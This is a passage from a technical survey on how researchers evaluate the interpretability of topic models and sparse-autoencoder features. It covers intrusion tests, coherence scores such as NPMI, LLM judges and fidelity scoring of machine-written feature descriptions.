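Here $\hat\theta^m_{d,j}$ is the model's estimate of topic $j$'s share of document $d$, $j_*$ is the true intruder, and $j_s$ is the topic that judge $s$ chose. Suppose the three genuine topics have shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, the intruder has 0.01, and there are eight judges. Six find the intruder and contribute zero each. One picks the topic with a share of 0.15, which contributes log(0.01/0.15) = −2.71, and another picks the topic with a share of 0.50, which contributes log(0.01/0.50) = −3.91. The average is −0.83, and the best possible score is zero. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to zero, while the article "Book", which covers history,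 science and commerce, scored near the bottom.

Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, found a serious flaw in this formula. They deliberately built a 100-topic model that gave every topic nearly the same share of every document. The two logarithms are then almost equal whatever the judge chooses, so even random answers score close to zero. On Associated Press articles, this model scored −0.12, much better than LDA's −0.78, although judges found its intruder only 39% of the time, compared with 84% for LDA. Bhatia and colleagues recommend counting correct answers in this task too.

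The same model also shows why both tasks are useful. Its topics were clusters of similar words, such as river, creek, lake, rivers and dam. These lists were easy to read but described the documents badly.

### Better prediction and less interpretable topics

Chang and colleagues compared LDA, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) and the correlated topic model (CTM). pLSI is an older model that fits each document's topic shares separately, without assuming any distribution. CTM extends LDA by allowing some topics to occur together more often than others. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 New York Times articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which gave 18 fitted models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, did both intrusion tasks, with eight workers on each.

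They also tested prediction in the usual way, fitting the models to 80% of the documents and computing the probability of the words in the rest. CTM generally did best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its perplexity was about 1,615, meaning it was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among that many equally likely words. The perplexity was 1,680 for LDA and 1,695 for pLSI.

The judges ranked the models differently. On word intrusion, CTM had the worst topics and LDA usually had the best. Models with more topics predicted better, but judges found the intruding words in their topics less often. On topic intrusion, LDA and pLSI again generally beat CTM. Their scores hardly changed with the number of topics, while CTM's fell as its predictions improved.

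This was surprising because researchers had been choosing models by how well they predicted text and then presenting the topics as meaningful. The result doesn't prove a general law, though, because the differences in prediction were small and each trend line for one model on one collection has only three points, one for each number of topics tested. Chang and colleagues also point out that CTM may have faced a harder test because its topics are correlated, so an intruder could easily come from a closely related topic.

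*Continual Neural Topic Model* (2025) shows a similar conflict more directly, because users can adjust the balance with one setting. Raising that setting from 0.10 to 0.90 improved topic quality but worsened prediction on two collections of research papers.

For concept features, the closest parallel comes from Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They wanted to know what drives the choices of language models that act as judges. They collected choices from three such models on 27,734 pairs of responses from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and extracted 32 features with each of five methods:

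| Method | Interpretable features out of 32 | AUC for GPT-5.1's choices | AUC for Claude Sonnet 4.5's | AUC for Gemini 3 Flash's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE, most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
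| Supervised network, then SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. The plain SAE has the same design as WIMHF's. The third method trains an SAE with 128 features and uses Lasso to keep the 32 that best predict the judge's choices. The supervised methods first train a neural network to predict the judge's choices, then extract features from a layer of 32 numbers near its output. Some rows give a range because the features depend on which judge's choices the method was predicting.

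The supervised features predict far better than the unsupervised ones. For GPT-5.1, their gain over chance is 0.31, against 0.13 for the best unsupervised method. But at most 6 of the 32 are interpretable, compared with 18 for the plain SAE. "Interpretable" means that a written description passed a statistical check on new pairs, much like the fidelity check in WIMHF, and no one ran an intrusion test.

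Some of this gap may reflect differences between the two models more than a conflict between prediction and interpretability. The supervised network receives the user's prompt as well as the responses and can combine them in non-linear ways, while the model that checks the descriptions receives only the two responses. A feature such as "answers the question that was asked" could therefore help prediction a great deal and still fail the check.

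Among the unsupervised methods, interpretability and prediction hardly conflict. Replacing PCA with the SAE raises the number of interpretable features from 4 to 18 and lowers the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02.

### From topic words to learned features

Researchers soon applied word intrusion to word embeddings. They could treat any coordinate of an embedding like a topic by sorting the vocabulary by its value. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) did this with GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sets of word embeddings with 300 coordinates per word. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, an early relative of the SAEs in WIMHF, to turn each embedding into 1,000 coordinates, most of them zero.

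For each coordinate, workers saw its top four words and one intruder. The intruder ranked in the bottom half for that coordinate and in the top 10% for at least one other. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted, with a random choice if all three disagreed. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

| Starting embeddings | Original coordinates | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
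| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

The original coordinates score barely above chance, which is direct evidence that they mean little to a reader. SPINE's scores are high, but they come from a majority vote, which gives somewhat higher scores than model precision would. If each worker finds the intruder 60% of the time and errors are spread evenly over the other words, model precision is 60% but the majority vote gives 72%.

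SPINE's readable coordinates didn't consistently make the embeddings less useful. Of seven standard tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, SPINE beat the original GloVe embeddings on six and the original word2vec embeddings on three. When Subramanian and colleagues used 2,000 or more coordinates, interpretability improved again but performance on the tasks dropped severely.

Girrbach and Akata used word intrusion to test topics they built from SAE features, with the language model Phi-4 as the judge. They gave it five of a topic's top 20 words and one intruder. Across five text collections, it found the intruder an average of 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500. The best of eight neural topic models reached 45% and 32%, and the weakest was at chance with 500 topics. The SAE topics clearly did better on this test, but part of their advantage may come from how they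 were formed. Girrbach and Akata grouped features whose characteristic words had similar embeddings, which would tend to produce lists of related words.

Most SAE features have no word list, so the natural choice is to build intrusion tests from the texts that activate them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did this for SAEs trained on the internal activations of SmolLM2, a small language model. Each question contained four 32-token passages that activate a feature and one intruder that activates other features but not the one being tested. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting wouldn't give it away. Random guessing would again be right 20% of the time.

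They wanted to test the feature without a description because a poor description can make a clear feature look bad. They also doubted that every understandable feature can be summed up in a phrase. On this view, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it, even if the person can't say how.

Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 features. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores across the features. It mostly scored lower than the humans, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27%, and its scores correlated less with the human scores.

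This is good evidence that a strong language model can stand in for people on this task, although the human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know far more about such features than most readers. They also compared two human judges on 40 features, with only three to five questions per feature, and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one judge and 0.69 with the other.

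The four activating passages in a question always had similar activation strengths, so the test could also show whether weak activations mean anything. Human accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and up to 20% lower for the weakest, though still well above chance. In a variant, all five passages activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in strength. When the other four were among the strongest tenth and the intruder among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Its accuracy should have been close to 20% if strong and weak activations had the same meaning. The top examples that WIMHF's descriptions are based on may therefore not be typical.

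### Easy intruders and specialised topics

An intrusion score depends on the intruder as much as on the topic. If four texts are bulleted lists about cooking and the fifth is a paragraph about tax law, a judge can pick out the intruder without noticing any particular concept.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how large this problem can be. They studied an SAE trained on a model that predicts protein structure, and had a language model judge which of five protein fragments was the intruder. The language model was right 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge's instructions were to start from the amino acids, which probably made the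 problem worse. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acids when testing for anything subtler.

With ordinary topic words the effect seems smaller. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested six kinds of topic model on articles in the philosophy of science. They chose intruders about as frequent as the topic's own words, but some were still closer in meaning to the topic than others, and closer intruders were harder to find. The correlation between closeness and detection was only −0.145, and correcting for closeness didn't change the ranking of the models. But average closeness differed between models, so a model could score better just because its intruders were easier to find.

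Passing an intrusion test with difficult intruders still doesn't show that a topic differs from the model's other topics. A model could return the same readable topic ten times and score well. Prouteau and colleagues therefore added a task in which judges see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. Top2Vec, the model with the lowest intrusion score, came first on this task.

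Meaningful topics can also fail an intrusion test. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from their collections because early judges had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. That made the task fairer to the judges, but it also removed names like Manigat and Namphy, which can be the best clue to what a topic is about. The "taxis" topic may also have been meaningful. The articles came from a New York newspaper, and a reader who followed the city's taxi disputes might not have found the word odd.

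A topic made up of familiar words may still make sense only to someone who knows the collection. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found that only 23% of judges spotted the intruder in topics drawn from a newspaper's property listings and obituaries. Words like "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker" seem to have little in common until the reader thinks of a house for sale. A low score from general readers is therefore weak evidence against a specialised topic. Prouteau and colleagues addressed this by hiring philosophy students trained in the philosophy of science.

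### An intrusion test for pairs of responses

WIMHF's features describe differences between responses, so an intrusion test for them must use pairs of responses as items. For the feature "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options", the researcher draws four pairs on which it is active at a similar strength and puts the response with more of the concept first in each. The judge sees these pairs and an intruder in random order, and picks the pair whose responses differ in another way. In the table below, the first responses in the first three rows are based on real ones from Community Alignment, and everything else except the tuxedo is invented.

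| Subject | First response | Second response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal outfit | suggests renting or buying second-hand | recommends a black tuxedo |
| Building a website | opens with the environmental impact of hosting | compares website builders |
| Growth of remote work | discusses carbon emissions from commuting | discusses flexible hours |
| Kitchen gifts | suggests a repairable pan with little packaging | suggests a popular gadget |
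| Weekend trip (intruder) | recommends an exclusive hotel | recommends a hostel |

The intruder should have an activation of zero on the sustainability feature and a strong activation on another one, here luxury. This adapts the two conditions of Chang and colleagues: the pair doesn't belong to the group, but its two responses still differ noticeably. The intruder should also match the other pairs on anything a judge might use as a shortcut, especially the difference in length, the formatting and the general subject. If the four genuine pairs are all about shopping, the intruder should be too. The judge shouldn't see the users' questions, because the SAE never received them.

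A harder version uses a fifth sustainability pair as the intruder but reverses its order, so the greener response comes second. Judges can find it only if they notice which response is greener, not just that sustainability comes up. This would be a useful check on negatively worded features such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions".

With five pairs, guessing is right 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher wants to distinguish guessing from 60% accuracy, slightly below the human average that Paulo and Belrose found, and accepts at most a 5% risk of passing a meaningless feature. With eight answers, at least five must be correct, and a feature with a true accuracy of 60% would pass only 59% of the time. With 15 answers, at least seven must be correct, and the same feature would pass 90% of the time. In their 2021 study, Hoyle and colleagues used a different calculation and also arrived at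 a minimum of 15 judges per topic. They considered the eight in the original experiment too few.

The 15 answers should come from 15 different sets of pairs, each with a different judge, since a single set could be easy by accident. If all 32 features were meaningless, an average of about 0.6 features would still pass by chance. Requiring nine correct answers instead of seven reduces this to about 0.03, but a feature that judges get right 60% of the time then passes only 61% of the time. Seven seems better for a first look at a list of features, as long as the researcher retests the most interesting ones on new pairs.

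The main drawback is reading time. If the responses average 150 words, each set of 1,500 words takes about six minutes to read, and collecting fifteen answers for each of 32 features would take 48 hours. Showing only the opening sentences would be quicker, but it might cut out the passage that matters, and an SAE trained on embeddings of whole responses doesn't indicate where that passage is. It is more practical to have people judge a sample of the features and a language model judge all of them, and to rely on the model only if its judgments agree with people's on the sample.

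The researcher should also give the language model some sets with an obvious answer. Jedryszek and Crook's judge scored 17% on such sets when they limited its output to 16 tokens and 97% when they allowed 512. Without those sets, they could easily have concluded that the features were meaningless.

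## Coherence scores and their failure to track human judgment

Topic modellers also found human tests slow and expensive, and most eventually stopped running them. A developer tries many versions of a model before settling on one. Hoyle and colleagues (2021) tried 164 settings for each of three types of model, fitting at least 492 models, and asked people to judge six of them. The surveys cost $2,085, including a pilot. At that rate, judging all 492 would have cost about $170,000.

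Computing a score from a topic's word list takes almost no effort. Researchers in machine translation and automatic summarisation had already found automatic scores that agreed well with human judges, which let them compare systems on a large scale. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) set out to find such scores for topics.

### Scoring a topic by its word pairs

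Words that belong to the same subject tend to occur near each other. "Goal" and "match" share a sentence far more often than "goal" and "senate" do. A coherence score measures how often pairs of a topic's top words occur together in a large collection of text, called the reference corpus. Two words often count as occurring together if they appear within the same ten words of running text. The topic's score is the average or sum over all possible pairs, of which there are 45 for the usual ten top words.

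The most widely used score is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words $w_i$ and $w_j$,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}=\frac{\log\big(p_{ij}\,/\,(p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities that a ten-word window contains the first word and the second word, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that it contains both. The fraction inside the upper logarithm is the ratio of how often the words occur together to how often they would by chance, and its logarithm is the plain pointwise mutual information (PMI). Dividing by $-\log p_{ij}$ scales the result to run from −1, for words that never occur together, through 0, for words that occur independently, to 1, for words that always occur together.

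| Pair | $p_i$ | $p_j$ | $p_{ij}$ | Ratio to chance | NPMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two common words | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Two rare words | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 8,000 | 0.95 |
| The common pair, 100 times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 1,000 | 0.64 |

The common pair scores log 10 divided by −log 0.002, or 2.30/6.21 = 0.37. The rare pair scores 8.99/9.43 = 0.95. Part of that difference is justified, because each rare word appears beside the other 80% of the time, compared with 20% and 10% for the common words. The words in the last row overlap exactly as much as the common pair but are a hundred times rarer, and their score is still higher, at 0.64.

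This is reasonable for a measure of statistical association, because two rare words would hardly ever appear together by chance. But people use the score to estimate how easily a reader will see a theme, and readers are less likely to know rare words.

### Validation on classical models

Newman and colleagues asked nine people to rate 237 LDA topics, drawn from news articles and books, on a scale from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). The raters considered whether they could think of a short label for the topic and imagine using it to search for documents on a subject. All nine gave a 3 to a topic beginning with space, earth, moon and science, and a 1 to a topic beginning with king, bond, berry, bill and ray. According to Newman and colleagues, such useless topics were stable features of the data and not accidents of the model, which makes them an early example of topics that are stable but not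 meaningful.

They compared the ratings with fifteen automatic scores. PMI computed from Wikipedia was the most reliable. Its rank correlation with the human ratings, using the median over word pairs, was 0.78 for news and 0.74 for books, close to a single rater's correlation with the other raters (0.79 and 0.82). A score that counted the topic's words in the titles of Google search results did slightly better on news, at 0.80, but reached only 0.51 on books. Even in this first study, a score's performance could depend heavily on the collection.

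In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) fitted LDA with 500 topics to 300,000 abstracts of grants and papers from the US National Institutes of Health. Two experts on neurological disorders judged 148 of the topics and rated 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. A common fault was chaining, as in a topic that begins with "acids", "fatty" and "nucleic". Fatty acids and nucleic acids are both real subjects, but only the word "acids" connects them.

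Their score needs no outside reference corpus. It uses counts from the documents the model was fitted to:

$$C=\sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{D(v_m,v_l)+1}{D(v_l)}$$

The $v$'s are the topic's top $M$ words in order, $D(v_l)$ is the number of documents that contain $v_l$, and $D(v_m,v_l)$ is the number that contain both words. One chained topic mixed ageing with diseases of the blood. "Aging" occurred in 487 documents, of which 53 also contained "lifespan" and none contained "globin". The pair with "lifespan" contributes log(54/487) = −2.2 and the pair with "globin" contributes log(1/487) = −6.2, so a topic with many pairs of words that never occur together gets a very low score.

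Mimno and colleagues' coherence score separated good topics from the rest with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for a count of the words assigned to each topic and 0.64 for PMI. The score also detected a kind of fault that word intrusion can miss. One bad topic joined cannabinoids to an unrelated protein through the word "receptor". Eight of ten other experts given the intrusion task found the added word, "virus", because it was unrelated to either half. So an automatic score was not necessarily a poor substitute for a human test.

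*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) did the most to establish NPMI. The researchers collected new human ratings for the topics of the 18 fitted models from Chang and colleagues' original intrusion experiment. Averaged over each model's topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.98 on the New York Times when the reference corpus came from the same source as the topics. Plain PMI correlated at only 0.49 on Wikipedia.

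These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each comes from nine fitted models, and with nine independent points an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true one from about 0.6 to 0.98. Each point is also an average over at least 50 topics, so errors on individual topics largely cancel. Lau and colleagues found this when they trained a program to do the word intrusion task. With a matching reference corpus, the better version's results correlated with people's at over 0.9 for whole models. For single topics, the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.65, while two groups of people correlated with each other at about 0.75. The single-topic correlations are the relevant ones for someone deciding which of 32 features to believe.

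In 2015 Michael Röder, Andreas Both and Alexander Hinneburg compared coherence scores with human judgments more systematically. They are now associated with $C_v$, the main alternative to NPMI. As Prouteau and colleagues describe it, $C_v$ gives each top word a list of its NPMI values with the topic's other top words, combines these lists into one for the whole topic, and measures how closely each word's list resembles the combined one. Two words can therefore count as related because they appear with the same other words, even if they rarely appear together. $C_v$ usually counts co-occurrences within a window of 110 words instead of ten.

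### The same scores on neural topic models

The evidence for these scores came from LDA and closely related models, but developers then used the scores to show that neural topic models were better than LDA. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed more coherent topics. None included a systematic human evaluation. NPMI was the usual measure, but only 28% of the papers that reported a coherence score said which reference corpus they used. Several counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a version of NPMI that no one had compared with human judgments. Only 13% tuned all the models they compared, so some of the older models may have scored lower because nobody had tuned them.

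Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing experiment, comparing LDA with two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE (D-VAE) and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM), which builds its topics from word embeddings. They fitted each model with 50 topics, once to New York Times articles and once to Wikipedia articles, and followed the usual practice of keeping the settings with the highest NPMI. For each topic, at least 15 people rated it on a three-point scale and at least 15 did the word intrusion task.

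D-VAE scored far higher than the other models on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. Human judgments gave no such ranking, because D-VAE did better on intrusion, LDA did better on the ratings, and the models were close on both. Average intrusion accuracy was between 70% and 80% for every model, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

For single topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and people's judgments ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, depending on the task, the collection and which of two large reference corpora supplied the counts. For $C_v$ it ranged from 0.32 to 0.46. Newman and colleagues had found much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.78. Some of the drop may come from the choice of topics, because correlations tend to shrink when topics vary less in quality. Newman and colleagues had deliberately picked collections that would give topics of mixed quality, whereas Hoyle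 and colleagues had already discarded the settings with low scores. But developers choose between models in this upper range, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for them.

To find out how often a score would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues pooled the 150 topics from each collection, drew two random sets of 50 and treated them as the output of two competing models. They tested whether the two sets differed significantly in their automatic scores and in their human judgments, and repeated this 1,000 times. When NPMI differed significantly, the human judgments showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases. The lowest such rate for any score was 19%, for $C_v$. When NPMI was about equal for the two sets, the human judgments still differed 47% to 78% of the time.

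### Rare words and specialised topics

The topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most suggest one reason:

| First words of the topic | Model | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Judges who found the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | D-VAE | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
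| city, mayor, state, New York, New York City | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports. They are rare elsewhere and constantly appear together, like the rare pair in the worked example. "City" and "mayor" appear in many kinds of articles, often without each other, so their NPMI is low even though they are clearly related.

Judges were less likely to say they knew a topic's words when its NPMI or $C_v$ was higher, with a correlation of −0.29. They were familiar with the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, the model with the highest NPMI. On Wikipedia, one of D-VAE's top topics was spore, basidia, spores, mycologist and hyphae, with an NPMI of 0.46, while LDA's topic of station, line, bridge, railway and trains scored 0.27.

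Judges may underrate a topic because they don't know its words. A topic about fungi got an average rating of 2.6 from people who knew its words and 2.1 from people who didn't. Hoyle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the answers from judges who didn't know the words. D-VAE's results improved, and the correlation between NPMI and people's judgments rose to between 0.39 and 0.59 with Wikipedia as the reference corpus. But at least one in six of the significant differences was still false for the best score, so unfamiliar words explain only some of the disagreement.

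Another possible reason is that neural models have a built-in advantage on NPMI. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that common methods of training word embeddings approximately compress a table of PMI values. A model that starts from such embeddings could put words with high PMI into the same topic whether or not the topic is informative about the documents. Hoyle and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt NPMI. It is plausible, but their results don't support it very well, because ETM, the only one of the three models designed around word embeddings, came last on NPMI.

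### New collections

In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (2021), Caitlin Doogan and Wray Buntine found, as Hoyle and colleagues report, that a score that predicts interpretability on one kind of text may fail to do so on another. They also warned that scores designed for older models may not suit newer ones. They proposed starting from how people use topics, which is mainly to explore a collection and label what they find. They define an interpretable topic as one that people can label easily and whose label they agree on. This is a stricter requirement than coherence, because ten coherent words can still leave two readers with different ideas of the topic, as with "Gun rights" and "American culture wars".

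The 2026 study by Prouteau and colleagues tests the scores in a specialised field, the philosophy of science. Of their six models, Top2Vec had the highest $C_v$, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the worst result on word intrusion, where judges found the added word 69% of the time. BERTopic had the second-lowest $C_v$, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the best intrusion result, at 90%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between $C_v$ and intrusion results is about −0.6. Six models are far too few to show that the true relationship is negative, and the margins of error on the intrusion results are wide, but the study shows no sign of the strong positive correlations that made these scores popular.

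Neither unfamiliar vocabulary nor unusually difficult intruders explains Top2Vec's result well. The judges had training in the field, so they should have recognised most of the words, and the intruders were less similar to the topic's own words than in most of the other models. The choice of reference corpus may have contributed. Prouteau and colleagues computed $C_v$ from the philosophy articles themselves, and they suspect that a broader collection would match readers' general knowledge better. Hoyle and colleagues similarly found that counts from Wikipedia predicted people's judgments best, even for topics from the New York Times. But Lau and colleagues mostly got the best results with a reference corpus that matched the one the topics came from. Researchers seem to have no reference corpus they can rely on without checking.

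### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly score a topic by giving its words to a language model instead of using word counts. Dominik Stammbach and colleagues tried this in 2023, and Xiaohao Yang and colleagues developed it further in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2025). A language model needs no reference corpus, and it can identify "city" and "mayor" as related even if they rarely appear in the same ten-word window. It can also interpret specialist terms such as "hyphae". Its judgments of esoteric topics may therefore be closer to an expert's than to an average reader's, which helps only if experts will use the topics.

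The reported gains of SAE-TM, Girrbach and Akata's method for building topics from SAE features, were all measured with raters of this kind. Besides the intrusion test, they had the language model Phi-4 rate how well each topic's top 20 words belong together, from 0 to 100. Averaged over five text collections, SAE-TM scored 77 with 50 topics and 71 with 500, compared with 70 and 60 for the best of the eight neural models. SAE-TM was ahead at every number of topics they tried, and it also had a large lead on intrusion.

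Some individual results show how little a rating can mean by itself. On a collection of tweets, a neural model called FASTopic collapsed and returned effectively the same topic 50 times. Its average rating was 61, while AVITM, which returned 50 distinct topics from the same tweets, got 60. The rating prompt shows one topic at a time, so Phi-4 could not detect the repetition. The intrusion test did reveal it. An intruder from another topic was a word from the same list, and Phi-4 found it only 14% of the time, slightly less than the 17% expected from guessing. Girrbach and Akata report a separate measure of diversity for this reason, and SAE-TM usually comes second on it.

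Girrbach and Akata also checked whether topics fit the documents they are assigned to. For each document, Phi-4 judged one topic that the topic model had marked as active and one that it had not. SAE-TM again did better than the best neural model, but Phi-4 accepted only 38% of its active topics as relevant, compared with 29% for the neural model. A coherent list of words that doesn't describe the document is of little use for measuring what a collection contains. Girrbach and Akata suggest that many active topics are relevant but too broad for the judge to connect with the text, which may explain some of the failures.

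The neural models in the comparison also did surprisingly badly. With 50 topics, Phi-4 found the intruder 21% of the time for D-VAE and 22% for ETM, barely above chance. Hoyle and colleagues had measured 70% to 80% for the same two kinds of model with human judges. The studies differ in many ways, including the collections, the settings and the judge, and Girrbach and Akata drew the words from each topic's top 20 instead of its top ten. Still, the gap is large enough to warrant having people judge both sets of topics before concluding that SAE-TM outperforms neural topic models by the margin in the table. The comparison also leaves out LDA, which had done about as well as D-VAE and ETM when people were the judges.

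The results are good evidence that word lists built from SAE features can get high coherence ratings from a language model, even when there are hundreds of lists. They are weaker evidence that people would prefer these topics, because Girrbach and Akata relied on earlier studies for the claim that language models agree with human judges and did not repeat the check on their own topics. The results provide very little evidence about features like those in WIMHF, which have no word lists.

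### How a validated score stops working

A simple calculation shows how a score can work on one class of model and fail on the next without any change to its formula. Suppose that a topic's score is the sum of its clarity to readers and an unrelated bonus for rare words, with both following a normal distribution. Let the standard deviation of clarity be 1 and that of the bonus be $r$. The correlation between score and clarity, and the share of any gain in score that reflects a gain in clarity, are then

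$$\text{correlation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},\qquad \text{real share of a gain}=\frac{1}{1+r^2}.$$

If the older models all use fairly ordinary words, the bonus varies little. With $r=0.5$, the correlation is 0.89, so the score would do well in a validation study. On average, 80% of any advantage in score is an advantage in clarity. If a new class of models produces topics that range from everyday words to technical abbreviations, so that $r=2$, the correlation falls to 0.45 and only 20% of an advantage in score is an advantage in clarity. A developer who still trusts the old validation study and keeps the highest-scoring of 164 settings will mostly be selecting for rare words.

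Real scores have more than one source of error, and nobody has measured $r$ for actual topic models. But the example separates two easily confused effects. Applying the score to a new class of model weakens it before anyone tries to raise it, and optimisation then turns that weakness into a systematic bias. Hoyle and colleagues point out that an earlier neural model had reached much higher NPMI values than any in the study by Lau and colleagues, so there was no human evidence about what such high values meant.

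A coherence score can still identify bad topics when the model has been designed to improve it. Mimno and colleagues went on to build a variant of LDA that favours topics whose words share documents, which is nearly what their score measures. To check whether the score still matched human judgment, they asked their experts to judge 200 topics from the new model and ordinary LDA, shuffled together so that no one could tell which was which. The score still identified the bad topics well, with an AUC of 0.83 for the new model and 0.80 for LDA. It was less clear that the new model produced better topics. Its average coherence was higher, but 13.5% of its topics were bad, compared with 16.5% for LDA. That difference is not statistically significant, and with about 100 topics from each model, the experts could only have detected a much larger one.

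The same check is practical for concept features, but its timing matters. Mimno and colleagues asked for new judgments after they had optimised the model, on topics from the model they meant to use. A researcher who tries several SAEs and keeps the one with the best scores would likewise need people to judge features from that SAE. The timing also matters for fidelity, a newer proxy that WIMHF optimises when it chooses between descriptions.

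## Machine-written descriptions and the fidelity score

Fidelity replaces a slow human judgment with a number that a program can compute for every feature, as coherence scores did for topics. It improves on coherence scores by comparing a description with the feature's activations, so a wrong description should get a low score. But a feature can pass WIMHF's check with quite a low score, and some kinds of error don't affect the score.

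### Descriptions of single neurons

The method began as a way to interpret the individual units, or neurons, inside a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a short explanation of a neuron in the older model GPT-2, based on passages where the neuron was active. Using only this explanation, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, a method now called simulation scoring.

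OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. In a summary that AI Singapore reposted in 2024, the researchers said that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. They could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanations based on how the neurons responded.

Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, under which a neuron should be active on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates.

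An explanation can fail this standard by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such scores, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It covers every activation (high recall) but also many passages where the feature is inactive (low precision). The description "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high precision but misses the activations after "won't" (low recall). Simulation scoring favours broad descriptions because it mostly uses passages on which the feature is active.

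To correct this, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced detection scoring in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model reads the description and a mixture of activating and non-activating passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. They argue that the non-activating passages matter more, since a typical SAE feature in a language model is active on less than 0.01% of the text. A related test, fuzzing, marks particular tokens, and the model judges whether they are the activating ones. A description that names the right word but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

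### Scoring a description of a pair

WIMHF adapts this method to pairs of responses. It tells GPT-5 that the responses in every pair "differ along a single feature axis" and asks for exactly one concise description, without comparative words such as "more". GPT-5 is not given the option to answer that the five pairs have nothing in common, so even a feature with no theme gets a description, and only the fidelity check can remove it.

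The judge is a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. It sees a pair and the description but not the feature's activation, and answers +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. Here is an invented example for "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options", with six pairs instead of 300:

| Pair | Activation | Judge's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.0 | +1 |
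| 2 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.0 | −1 |

Both columns average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which gives $3.0/\sqrt{10.5\times 4}\approx 0.46$. The judge chose the right response in two of the six pairs and the wrong one in two others, but the two correct answers were on the strongest activations, which count most. Even a judge who got all six right would score only 0.88, because the answers record the direction of a difference but not its size.

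### What a feature needs to pass

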